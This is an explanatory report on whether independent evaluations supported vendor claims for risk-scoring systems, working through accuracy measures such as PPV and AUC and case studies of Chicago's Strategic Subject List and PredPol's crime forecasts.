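# When vendor effectiveness claims for risk-scoring systems failed independent evaluation

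## What risk scores claim and how the claims can be tested

Organisations that build or run risk-scoring systems usually make claims about how well those systems work. This report examines whether independent tests support those claims.

A risk score is a number or category that ranks people, places or cases by how likely some outcome is, such as a missed court date, a shooting, a fraudulent benefit claim or a case of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). A score's vendor is the organisation that builds or sells it, and its deployer is the agency or hospital that uses it on real people. Sometimes one body is both. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in places that use risk scores to help judges decide what happens to defendants before trial.

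### From records to a list

To build a score, developers collect past cases with known outcomes and the facts recorded about each case before the outcome, such as age, past arrests, blood pressure or school grades. A statistical procedure, from a simple regression to a large machine-learning model, then finds a formula that links those facts to the outcomes. For a new case, the formula returns the expected outcome for cases with the same recorded facts. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, write this as R(X) = E[Y | X], where X is the recorded facts and Y is the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not).

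The formula does not show what would prevent the outcome. The outcome, Y, is also limited to what the records contain. Police files contain arrests rather than crimes, so a score for reoffending is often a score for rearrest. Rearrest is then a proxy outcome, meaning a recorded event that stands in for the one the score is meant to predict.

A predicted probability has an effect only when someone acts on it. Usually the deployer picks a threshold and flags every case above it, or ranks the cases and works down from the top until staff run out of time. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which the state's education department built and runs, uses more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 5 to 8 to estimate the chance of finishing high school on time. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) describes the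 much simpler list that schools receive twice a year, with green, yellow or red beside each pupil's name.

Choosing a threshold means weighing harms, which requires judgement as well as data. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Performing major surgery on everyone above a 10% risk means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. A 5% threshold means accepting up to nineteen for each necessary one, and a 40% threshold means accepting up to three for every two. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40% for this model.

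### Three different claims

Three claims about a risk score are easily confused. The first is that it predicts the outcome, meaning that high-scoring cases have the outcome more often than low-scoring ones. The second is that it predicts better than the deployer's existing method or a very simple rule. The third and most ambitious is that using it improves results, such as more graduates, fewer deaths or less crime. A score can easily predict the outcome without predicting better than the alternatives or improving results.

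DEWS is a useful illustration because Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined all three, with nearly a decade of the department's own data. The score does predict. About 97% of the pupils it marked low-risk graduated on time, against 70% of those it marked high-risk, in a state where the overall rate is close to 90%. (So most of the pupils marked red graduated anyway.)

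A rule that uses only school and district characteristics, such as size, budget and the make-up of the local population, picks out pupils for extra help about as well as Wisconsin's dropout risk score does. Adding pupils' test scores, absences and disciplinary records improves the rule only slightly. This is partly because dropout in Wisconsin is so concentrated that five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts.

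The team estimated that the high-risk label raised a pupil's chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from -2% to 12%. The label may have helped or done nothing, and restricting the analysis to schools that actively used the system did not resolve the uncertainty.

A press officer could truthfully write that a system accurately identifies pupils at risk of dropping out, and most readers would conclude that it helps more of them finish school. Vendors can also retreat from a large claim to a smaller one. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) describes vendors who sell a predictive tool on the promise of full automation and, when it performs poorly, point to fine print warning customers not to rely on it alone.

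### Which study tests which claim

External validation tests whether a risk score predicts outcomes by running it on data from people or places not used to build it. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) insist in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that evaluators must use the model exactly as its makers specified it. If evaluators refit it to the new data first, they are testing a different model.

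Testing on new data matters because a formula can fit chance features of the old data along with the real pattern, which statisticians call overfitting. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) warns that a model often looks excellent in the data used to develop it and much worse in new data, even from the same population. The paper also criticises the word "validated", which suggests that a model has passed a test but only guarantees that somebody ran a study. Splitting one dataset at random and testing on the held-back part does not make the two parts independent, yet many studies go no further than this sort of internal check. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a systematic review of models that predict sepsis after major abdominal surgery, found that 15 of 45 studies had tested their main model with data from a later period, at another centre or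 through independent investigators.

**Does it predict better than the alternative?** The evaluator runs the score and the alternative, which can be very simple, on the same cases. Liu and colleagues describe the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in which researchers used a large study of children and their families to predict outcomes such as evictions, layoffs and school grades. The machine-learning entries did about as well as simple benchmarks that used a few well-chosen facts. Liu and colleagues want such benchmarks to be standard, partly because a simple rule costs much less to run.

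Comparing a risk score with a human decision-maker is difficult because of the selective labels problem. A defendant whom a judge keeps in jail cannot miss a court date, so the records lack outcomes for the people the judge considered risky. Analysts have ways around this, but their answers differ. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study in which judges released defendants with a predicted 75% risk of crime at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48% risk. This finding favours the algorithm, which would at least have been consistent, but a comparison in Dane County, Wisconsin, favoured the judge.

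**Does using a risk score improve results?** The cleanest test is a randomised controlled trial, and Dane County ran one on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, and these ratings feed into a recommendation for or against cash bail. A judge saw the PSA in a random selection of hearings and decided the rest without it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first write-up, said that this was, to its authors' knowledge, the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges.

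Randomising also makes a comparison possible despite the missing outcomes. Because the hearings were assigned at random, the share of defendants who would offend if released is the same in both groups and cancels out of the comparison. Analysts can then work out how much the score changed the judge's error rate without knowing the error rate itself. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) did this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, using interim data from about 1,900 hearings. The judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation in about 75% of cases when shown the PSA and about 70% when not, but the judge's decisions became no more accurate. Following the recommendation automatically would have produced significantly more errors for both missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved well without it.

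Raji and colleagues conclude that a score can affect outcomes only by changing someone's decisions, so evaluators should test separately whether decisions changed and whether the changes helped. In one large pilot that Liu and colleagues cite, randomly chosen caseworkers got access to a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers. They largely ignored it, so more accurate predictions would not have made it effective.

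Evaluators often have no randomised trial to draw on, so they compare flagged people with unflagged people who match them in every recorded respect. The two groups can still differ in ways the records leave out. The Wisconsin study used a cleaner version of this method, comparing pupils just on either side of the threshold, who were nearly identical apart from the label. The results apply mainly to pupils near the threshold. A plain before-and-after comparison is weaker than either method, because agencies tend to adopt scores in the middle of other reforms. Liu and colleagues caution that where jail populations fell after a pretrial score was introduced, it is hard to separate the score's effect from that of prosecutors changing their practices at the same time.

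### The accuracy figures

Suppose a score covers 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 will have the outcome. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the predicted outcome occurs, is 1%. Suppose also that the score has a sensitivity of 80% (the share of real cases that it flags) and a specificity of 90% (the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged). Both numbers sound respectable. The counts work out like this:

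| | Outcome occurs | Outcome does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,900 | 10,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 89,100 | 89,300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be real. Here it is 800 out of 10,700, or about 7.5%.

A vendor can truthfully advertise that a system catches 80% of cases, while a critic can truthfully say that more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong. The vendor compares the 800 people correctly flagged with everyone who has the outcome, and the critic compares them with everyone flagged. The vendor could also truthfully say that flagged people are seven and a half times as likely as average to have the outcome, or that the system classifies 89.9% of people correctly. The 89.9% figure is worthless as evidence that the system works, because a system that never flagged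 anyone would score 99%.

Whether a PPV of 7.5% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. At that rate, a system flags about 13 people for each real case it finds. That may be well worthwhile if each flag means a nurse spends two minutes at a bedside, but it is harder to justify if a flag stops someone's benefits.

The trouble in the example comes from the base rate more than from the score. In general,

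PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)).

If sensitivity and specificity stay the same and the base rate rises to 10%, the PPV rises to 47%. At a base rate of 50%, it is 89%. A tester can therefore easily make a score look better by assembling a sample in which half the people are known cases. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies and found that this design was common in the field. It then calculated the PPV in real populations for a score with indicative accuracy, slightly better than that of the score in the table. The PPV was 0.1% for suicide in the general population, where the base rate was 0.01%. Among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, it was 17% for suicide and 66% for repeated self-harm.

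Rare outcomes also make improvements look bigger than they are. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, imagine a method that raises the number of future killers correctly identified from 1 in 100,000 people to 6 in 100,000. That is a 500% improvement, but police would still have to reach 100,000 people to prevent six homicides, even if every intervention worked.

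Vendors often prefer to quote the AUC (area under the curve), which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random case scores higher than a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. What counts as high varies by field. Riley and colleagues note that 0.8 may be high where strong predictors exist, while 0.6 may be high where prediction is hard. The AUC depends only on the ranking. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from the ovarian tumour model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, even though the probabilities would then be too low to recommend major surgery for women who almost certainly have cancer. They also say there is no AUC above which a model counts as useful, because the measure does not account for the consequences of errors.

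Dividing the predictions by 100 would ruin the model's calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated score gives people a 20% risk, about 20 in every 100 of them will have the outcome. A model can predict the right total number of outcomes and still be wrong for some patients, but whether that matters depends on how the score is used. One of Riley and colleagues' examples predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. It got the total number of deaths almost exactly right but overestimated the risk for patients it placed above 20%. They still thought it might be useful, because doctors would make decisions at risks of around 5% to 10%, where its predictions were good.

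### What makes an evaluation independent

An independent evaluation is a test by people who neither built the system nor gain from its success. Independence varies in degree and depends heavily on funding, access to data and freedom to publish.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing AI systems, ranks audits at four levels, by how independent the auditor is. At the lowest level, an organisation reviews itself. At the second, the reviewer is another team under the same management, and at the third, it is a separate firm that the audited organisation pays. At the highest, another party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access rights. Most outside audits of algorithms today are at the third level. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns companies that build the most advanced AI models, adds rules against shopping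 around for a friendly auditor and a waiting period for people who move between industry and audit jobs. It also recommends that auditors choose their own measures. In the worked example, the choice of measure largely determines whether the headline figure is 80% or 7.5%.

Access to data is often the harder problem. Testing a score requires the scores and a record of what later happened to the people scored. The deployer usually holds the outcomes, and the vendor may treat the formula as a trade secret. Liu and colleagues say that vendors rarely disclose their inputs or methods. An outsider who has the scores and outcomes can still learn a good deal without the formula. The Wisconsin study was possible because the education department supplied the data.

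An evaluator also needs to be able to publish a bad result. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* makes maximum transparency the default, with enough detail for others to judge an evaluation's limits and, where feasible, repeat it. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let auditors publish a shortened or redacted version and keep the full text for boards, executives and sometimes regulators. Withholding the full text may be unavoidable where security is at stake, but the public must then rely, again, on claims it cannot fully check.

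Independent evaluators can also make mistakes, such as using the wrong threshold, an outdated version of the score or a poor proxy for the outcome. A vendor's objections on these grounds deserve consideration.

### How the cases were picked

The six cases are a Chicago police list of people at risk of gun violence, the crime forecasts of the company PredPol, the COMPAS score for reoffending, Michigan's automated findings of unemployment fraud, the welfare fraud scores of Rotterdam and Amsterdam, and a hospital warning system called the Epic Sepsis Model. In each case, a claim failed wholly or in part when outsiders checked it. A fair sample would also include claims that held up, so these cases can show how claims fail but not how often.

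Choosing other cases would have given a more favourable picture. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which an advising programme built on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. They also list one sepsis warning system that led to more treatment and another whose introduction coincided with fewer deaths. Measuring the usual gap between vendors' claims and independent test results requires studies that pool many tools, including those that worked.

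## Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2012 the Chicago Police Department began scoring people on their risk of involvement in gun violence. A team at the Illinois Institute of Technology, led by Miles Wernick, developed the scores with $3.8 million in federal grants. The department used them to compile its Strategic Subject List. The list identified individuals by name, whereas most crime-forecasting systems of the time, including PredPol (the next case), identified places.

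### Two counts and a curve

The idea came from the sociologist Andrew Papachristos, who had found that Chicago's homicides were concentrated in a small number of social networks. Police files do not show who is friends with whom, so the model used records of who was arrested together. Version 1, as Saunders and colleagues describe it, had two inputs, both based on these co-arrests. A first-degree link meant that someone arrested with the subject later became a homicide victim. A second-degree link meant that someone arrested with one of the subject's co-arrestees became a victim.

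The builders added up each person's links over the previous five years, gave recent ones more weight, and fitted a quadratic curve to the totals, so that each extra link raised the predicted risk by more than the one before. The curve rose fastest for people with the most links, and there were very few of them to check it against. For some of them, the predicted odds of becoming a homicide victim within two years were thousands of times higher than the general public's. Saunders and colleagues thought these odds probably reflected the shape of the curve more than the people's actual risk, so the highest risk multiplier the model would assign was "500+".

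The department planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each of its 22 districts, plus anyone who scored 500 or more. Headquarters staff then revised the names using their own intelligence information, so the 426 people on the list of 26 March 2013 were not simply the 426 highest scorers. District commanders had to act on the list, but headquarters gave them little guidance on how to do so.

### RAND's evaluation of the first year

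The department invited the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute, to evaluate the programme, and the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, funded the study. The RAND team, Saunders and colleagues, tested whether using the list reduced gun violence. They state that they did not test the model's validity.

Homicides fell after the list came out, but they were already falling before commanders had it, so the team could not credit the list with the decline. The team modelled the city's monthly homicide counts from 2004 onwards, allowing for the usual summer peaks, and found a drop of 3.9 homicides a month from April 2013. As a placebo test, they reran the analysis with false start dates. Each of the six months before April gave a larger drop than April did, up to 6.3 a month for February.

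The other test compared people on the list with similar people who were not. The department would not assign people to the list at random, but its hand-editing had left some high scorers off and let some lower scorers on, so the two groups' risk scores overlapped. The team started with 17,754 unlisted people who had at least one link to a homicide victim. It used their age, race, arrest history, risk score and other characteristics to estimate each person's probability p of being listed, known as a propensity score. Each unlisted person then received a weight of p/(1 − p), so people who resembled list members counted for much more than the rest. The weighted group had an effective sample size of about 273 people. Its average risk score was still lower than the list's (209 against 269), and the team adjusted for this in a further regression.

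List members were not significantly less likely than the comparison group to become victims. The odds ratio, where 1 means no difference, was 0.80 for becoming a shooting victim and 1.04 for becoming a homicide victim. The paper's standard errors imply wide 95% confidence intervals, roughly 0.4 to 1.7 for shootings and 0.3 to 3.9 for homicides. The list could therefore have halved its members' odds of being shot, or raised them by half, without the study detecting it.

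The only significant difference was in arrests for shootings, where people on the list had 2.88 times the comparison group's odds of arrest. There were 9 such arrests among the 426 people listed and 5 in the matched group, with an implied confidence interval of about 1.2 to 6.7. The result could mean that the list somehow provoked shootings, or that police solved more of them. Police told Saunders and colleagues that they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, which would lead to more arrests without more violence. The researchers leaned towards this explanation but could not confirm it, partly because the police data included dates for only five of the nine shootings.

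Police also made little use of the list, so there was not much of a programme to evaluate. RAND staff watched 48 presentations at the meetings where district commanders answer to headquarters for crime, and in 69% of them nobody mentioned the list. Most districts just told officers to contact the people on it, either by visiting them or by stopping them when they happened to see them. *Predictive Policing Did Nothing to Prevent Violence in Chicago* (Morris, 2016) reports that John Hollywood, one of the RAND authors, thought the programme "just got lost" among the city's other anti-crime initiatives. The disappointing result could therefore have come from a bad model, a bad response or both.

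Although the model was not validated, the team's counts give a rough idea of how well the list identified future homicide victims. Chicago had 405 homicides in the year after the list came out.

| Group | People | Homicide victims | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.70% |
| Not listed, linked to an earlier victim | 17,754 | 64 | 0.36% |
| Not listed, arrest record but no link | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |
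| No criminal record | almost 2 million | 85 | about 0.004% |

The death rate on the list was about twice that of linked people who were not on it, and more than twenty times that of other people with arrest records, so the links had predictive value. But the list included only 3 of the 405 victims, a sensitivity of 0.7%. Listing everyone with a link would have raised that to 67 victims, or 17%, but it would have meant listing about 270 people for each victim included.

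(The paper's discussion section gives the rate for the 17,754 linked people as 0.036%, a tenth of what its own counts produce. The smaller figure happens to match the rate for all unlisted people with arrest records, so the authors may have attached it to the wrong group.)

### From 426 names to 400,000 scores

By 2016 the department was using version 5, which had dropped the co-arrest links. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists its eight inputs: how often the person had been shot, how often they had been the victim of a serious assault, their age at their latest arrest, their arrests for violence, for weapons and for drugs, their gang affiliation, and whether their involvement in crime was rising or falling. Version 1 had estimated the risk of becoming a homicide victim, while version 5 estimated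 the risk of becoming a "party to violence" (the victim or the offender in a shooting) within 18 months.

Everyone Chicago police had arrested in the four years before the calculation received a score, whatever the arrest was for. By July 2018, 399,412 people had scores. People who had been shot but not arrested received no score. Version 6, renamed the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, replaced the earlier version in January 2019. It left out drug arrests and gang affiliation and sorted 313,513 people into five tiers. On its website, the Chicago Police Department put the risk in the top tier at 27% to 35%.

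In 2017, after a legal fight with the *Chicago Sun-Times*, the Chicago Police Department released the version 5 scores without names. It kept the formula secret, so outsiders worked backwards from the data. The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) estimated that each extra decade of age lowered a score by about 40 points out of 500. Posadas (2017), in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, calculated that age alone explained about 89% of the variation in scores. A rule like "youngest first" might therefore have predicted almost as well, though it might have done worse among the highest scorers, because having been shot or assaulted also counted heavily. Nobody seems to have published the comparison.

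### Three in four victims

In May 2016, as shootings rose, police superintendent Eddie Johnson began to cite the list in public. *More on CPD's "strategic subject list"* (Miller, 2016) quotes a news report in which Johnson said that about 78% of one weekend's homicide victims and about 84% of its nonfatal shooting victims were on the list, and that about 1,300 people on it were driving much of the bloodshed. *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot*, a syndicated report in the Star-Advertiser from the same month, gives similar police figures for the year to date, with more than 70% of people shot and more than 80% of people arrested for shootings on the list. It gives the number of people responsible for much of the violence as about 1,400.

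Together, these statements falsely implied that three-quarters of the city's shooting victims were on a police list of 1,400 people. The New York Times found that the 1,400 people with the highest scores accounted for less than 20% of Chicago's gun violence in 2016. The department declined to comment on the accuracy of Johnson's statement.

The three-quarters figure makes sense only if "the list" meant all or most of the 400,000 people with scores, and in that case it shows very little about the model. Saunders and colleagues found that 79% of homicide victims in 2013–14 already had a criminal history, so a list of everyone with an arrest record would have included about four in five victims without any scoring. The database went back only four years, so a list drawn from it should have included somewhat fewer, and "more than 70%" is about what one would expect. This is still much better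 than chance, since the people scored made up only about 15% of the city's population, but the arrest records alone could account for it. The drawback of such wide coverage was that only 3.6% of the people with scores had been a party to violence, according to a 2017 report in Chicago magazine.

It is unclear what the police meant by "the list" each time they used the term. A *Chicago Tribune* editorial that Miller quotes explained that Johnson's 1,300 people were those who scored "somewhere in the upper 200s or higher". In the released data, however, 287,404 people scored above 250, and the top 1,400 all scored 429 or more. In Ali's *Police Assign 'Heat Score' To 398,000 People To Track Violence* (2017), a police spokesman said that about 1,400 people scored 480 or more, which does not fit the released data either. A short list did exist in some form. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can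 police big data stop Chicago's spike in crime?* describes deputy chief Jonathan Lewin opening a list of about 1,400 names on a computer at headquarters. I can't tell what explains the discrepancies, but the charitable reading is that officials used the same name for a short list and a huge database, and took the size from the short list and the hit rate from the database.

The builders' claim was more modest and better supported. In a 2015 presentation that Saunders and colleagues cite, Wernick and Lewin reported that 29% of the 400 highest-scoring people were involved in gun violence within 18 months. Wernick later told The New York Times that the figure was about a third, and the newspaper found that the released data appeared to support this. However, the department adjusted scores after such incidents, so the newspaper's check was not a clean external validation. Someone with a score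 of 460 who was shot in April would have had a score of about 480 by July, so a few people may have reached the top because of the shootings that their scores seemed to predict. The newspaper judged this effect to be small.

A separate model provides better evidence that such predictions are possible. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* used Chicago police records on almost 644,000 people and tested its predictions on held-back data. Almost 17% of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk were shot within 18 months, 106 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. The builders' 29% is higher, but it also counts people arrested for shootings.

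The builders' figure of a third of 400 people is about 130, whereas about 2,250 people with scores were involved in a shooting or murder in 2016. A model's predictions can be accurate for its highest scorers and still miss most of the violence. The builders' figure is therefore compatible with the Times' finding that the top 1,400 accounted for under a fifth of the violence, but it does not support Johnson's claim.

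### "No longer relevant"

The Chicago Police Department replied within a week of the RAND study's publication, in *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016). It correctly noted that RAND had not evaluated the prediction model. It also said that version 1 was "nothing like the one in current use", that version 5 was "more than 3 times as accurate", and that RAND had covered only the programme's first few months, so its findings were "no longer relevant".

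The model had changed almost completely. The release does not define "accurate" or give any data. In the year RAND studied, 6.8% of the people on the first list were involved in a shooting, as victims or arrestees. At a steady rate, that would be about 10% over 18 months, and the later figure of 29% is nearly three times as high. The comparison is crude, since police staff had edited the first list by hand and the 29% is the builders' own figure, but the claim of a large improvement is believable.

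RAND's main finding was that listing people had not measurably protected them, and better predictions would not have answered that. The department's answer was Custom Notifications, a scheme in which police officers, community members and social workers visit people at high risk, warn them and offer help. The RAND study followed list members for a full year, and in that time only one of the 22 districts tried such visits, covering fewer than 5% of the people on the list. The release nevertheless presents the study as an evaluation of the scheme's earliest months.

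The visits did become more common. *Chicago* magazine reported that in 2016 the programme attempted 1,024 and completed 558, and that 26 people attended a follow-up meeting with police and support services. CBS News reported that 87% of the people warned over six years had not committed another violent offence. Without a comparison group this number is nearly impossible to interpret. About 93% of the people on the first list stayed out of shootings for a year, and hardly any of them had received a visit. (Shootings are a narrower category than violent offences, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.)

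The release also stated that the model did not use "which gang he or she is a member of". This was literally true, but most readers would have taken it to mean that the model did not use gang affiliation at all. Version 5 did use whether a person had a gang affiliation.

RAND's findings did not change Superintendent Johnson's message. Later that month, after Nykea Aldridge was fatally shot, he again said that 1,400 individuals "drive this gun violence", according to Filter's *The Lessons of Chicago's Disastrous "Crime Prediction" Experiment*.

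### What the Inspector General found

The department had said in its reply that it was working with RAND to evaluate the newer versions. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, neither the department nor RAND evaluated versions 2 to 5, even though federal money was available specifically for testing versions 5 and 6. The "repeated quantitative evaluations" the department had cited in 2016 were presumably done by the system's builders. *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (Hollywood, 2024) describes version 6's performance figures as self-reported and says the police never managed to integrate the models into their operations or validate them. The department eventually stopped that work and had RAND evaluate its real-time crime centres instead.

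The Inspector General found that nobody had updated Version 5's scores between August 2016, when the department defended it to RAND as the current version, and January 2019. The *Tribune* editorial had described the list as "generated daily". While the scores were frozen, people arrested for the first time had no score, and people who had stayed out of trouble kept their old one. The underlying data also had errors, such as missing ages and crimes recorded after a person's death, but these affected only a small share of people.

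Staff did not always understand the scores. The only training material for commanders dated from version 3 and still described the co-arrest links. One district commander estimated that 95% of people with scores were gang members or associates, but police records identified 16.3% as gang members.

The department's spokesman had told Ali the score was "not used for enforcement". But the Inspector General found that district commanders may have used it as one of ten criteria for choosing repeat offenders for tougher prosecution, and that officers had been quoting scores in arrest reports since March 2015. Senior police staff also said no outside agency could see the scores, but the county sheriff's office had access under a 2015 agreement. Wernick told *Chicago* magazine that nobody should use such a tool to arrest, harass or punish people.

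The Inspector General called the scores "unreliable", which a footnote defines as unfit for operational use rather than statistically invalid. Hollywood calls the forecasts statistically valid but too weak and general to guide action. The New York Times' analysis of the released data is the closest outsiders came to testing the predictions of a widely used version.

The department stopped using the model on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant ended. When it told the Inspector General in August that it planned to stop, it had not received the algorithm from the Illinois Institute of Technology, so it could not have kept the model running without the people who built it.

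## PredPol's crime forecasts in Los Angeles and Plainfield

PredPol sold police forces a daily list of places to patrol. Its forecasts marked squares about 500 feet (150 metres) across and, unlike Chicago's list, used no information about individuals. Two academics, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, co-founded the company. Los Angeles police began using its software in 2011.

### Crimes as aftershocks

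The method comes from seismology. An earthquake makes further earthquakes more likely for a while, and a burglary or car theft can likewise be followed by others close by. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divide a police area into boxes and give each box an expected rate of crime at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's background rate, which reflects its crime over the previous 365 days. The sum runs over past crimes in the box, at times tᵢ. Each crime adds risk that fades at a speed set by ω, and θ is the average number of further crimes each one triggers. The records do not show which crimes were triggered by earlier ones, so the software estimates the probability that an earlier crime triggered each later one, recalculates μ, θ and ω from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the values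 converge. It then ranks the boxes, and officers get a map of the top 20 for their shift.

Despite the emphasis on aftershocks, the maps changed slowly. In one Los Angeles division, 97% of the boxes reappeared the next day and 62% were still there a month later, so the forecasts seem to have depended mostly on the background rate.

### The founders' field trial

The best evidence for PredPol is the 2015 paper, which reports trials in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. Mohler and Brantingham were among its seven authors. Three others sat on the company's board of advisors, and the remaining two worked for the police forces in the trials.

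The Los Angeles trial ran in three divisions for a total of 510 days between 2011 and 2013. Each day a crime analyst and the algorithm separately chose boxes for the division, and a random draw decided whose map officers received. The maps looked identical, and officers did not know there were two kinds. To measure accuracy without patrols affecting the results, the team also ran silent tests, scoring maps that officers never received. This table shows the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes in those tests, along with the team's figures for random boxes and for simple maps of where crimes had occurred in the past three or seven days.

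| | Random boxes | 3-day map | 7-day map | Analyst | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 0.1% | 2.9% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 0.1% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 1.0% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.7% |

The algorithm caught 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. The two Kent differences are only just significant, and on a one-sided test, but the results all point the same way. The simple maps are a weaker check than they look, because the algorithm had a year of data and they had a week at most. A plain count of each box's crimes over the same year would have been a tougher rival. (Mohler and colleagues do cite earlier work on homicide in which a related model beat long-run maps.)

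The paper's other headline figure, a 7.4% reduction in crime, rests on much weaker evidence. The team compared each day's crime count with the number of minutes officers had spent in the boxes. On days with the algorithm's map, every extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4% of the 58 crimes the team's regression predicts with no patrols in the boxes.

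The random draw determined which map officers received, but not how long they spent in the boxes. They went when they had time to spare, and Mohler and colleagues infer from the length of the stops that new calls for service limited that time. Officers could therefore have spent less time in the boxes on high-crime days even if their patrols deterred nobody. On days with the analysts' maps, the relationship between patrol time and crime was about half as strong as on days with PredPol's maps, and it was not statistically significant. However, the paper's standard errors imply that the difference between the two relationships was not significant either.

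A cleaner test is to compare total crime on the two kinds of day, using the paper's counts. Foothill division had 346 crimes on 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. Southwest had 981 and 986, on 117 days each. North Hollywood had 8.7 and 8.9 crimes a day. Overall, crime was about 1% lower on the algorithm's days, which is well within the range of chance. The software may still have helped, because a trial of this size could easily have missed a real benefit of a few per cent. But the trial is good evidence only that the algorithm predicted crime better than these analysts.

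Other publications repeated the 7.4% without these qualifications. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) reports that the trial reduced expected crime by 7.4%, twice the reduction from the analysts' boxes. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places*, an entry in a catalogue of policing research, grades the trial "Very Rigorous" and "Effective".

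### Kent and Los Angeles lose interest

Kent Police adopted the software across the county in 2013, after a four-month trial in Medway during which street violence fell by 6%. Crime then rose in the first year of full use, which the police put down to officers not knowing how to use the system. Superintendent John Phillips of Kent Police later said, in BBC News' *Kent Police stop using crime predicting software*, that the software had a good record of predicting where crimes were likely, but that it was hard to show that the police had reduced crime with that information. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called Kent a "customer on pause".

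Los Angeles had the same difficulty on a larger scale. When the inspector general tried to relate patrol time to vehicle crime, the department's two tracking systems gave very different figures. The first depended on officers entering a code when they arrived and closing it when they left, while the second used the location of their cars. For 2018, the first system recorded 3,877 hours in PredPol boxes in Devonshire and the second recorded 901. For Harbor, the figures were 9 and 373.

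The car data suggested little deliberate patrolling. In January 2019, cars made 24,247 visits to boxes, of which 74% lasted less than a minute, so most were probably officers driving past. The most visited box, with 458 visits, contained a police facility. Officers in the trial had logged stops averaging 20 minutes. The inspector general found it difficult to conclude whether the system reduced crime and recommended that the department look for independent evaluations.

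MacDonald replied that it is "virtually impossible" to attribute a rise or fall in crime to one thing, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, as quoted by The Next Web (2019). He said he would have been "more surprised and suspicious" if the inspector general had found that PredPol reduced crime. That position is reasonable, but it is in tension with a paper in which the company's founders credit patrols using the forecasts with reducing crime by 7.4%.

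The department dropped PredPol in April 2020 because of the financial effect of COVID-19, according to a memo that BuzzFeed News obtained. Activists who had campaigned against the software said they had forced the decision. The department was getting the software free at the time of the 2019 review, but The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) quotes police chief Michel Moore citing projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

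Smaller customers' opinions were anecdotal and varied. Government Technology reports that police in Palo Alto got no value from the software, Mountain View found the results mixed, and a sergeant at the University of California, Berkeley, thought it seemed effective.

### Testing a forecast that patrols may falsify

PredPol's forecasts are hard to test in places where police act on them. If an officer parks in a marked box all evening and nothing happens, the forecast may have been wrong, or the officer may have scared off a burglar. A crime in the box does not settle much either, since officers may record offences that nobody would otherwise have reported. Defenders of the software can therefore count both outcomes as successes. A fairer test would check only the boxes that police did not visit, which requires records of where officers went.

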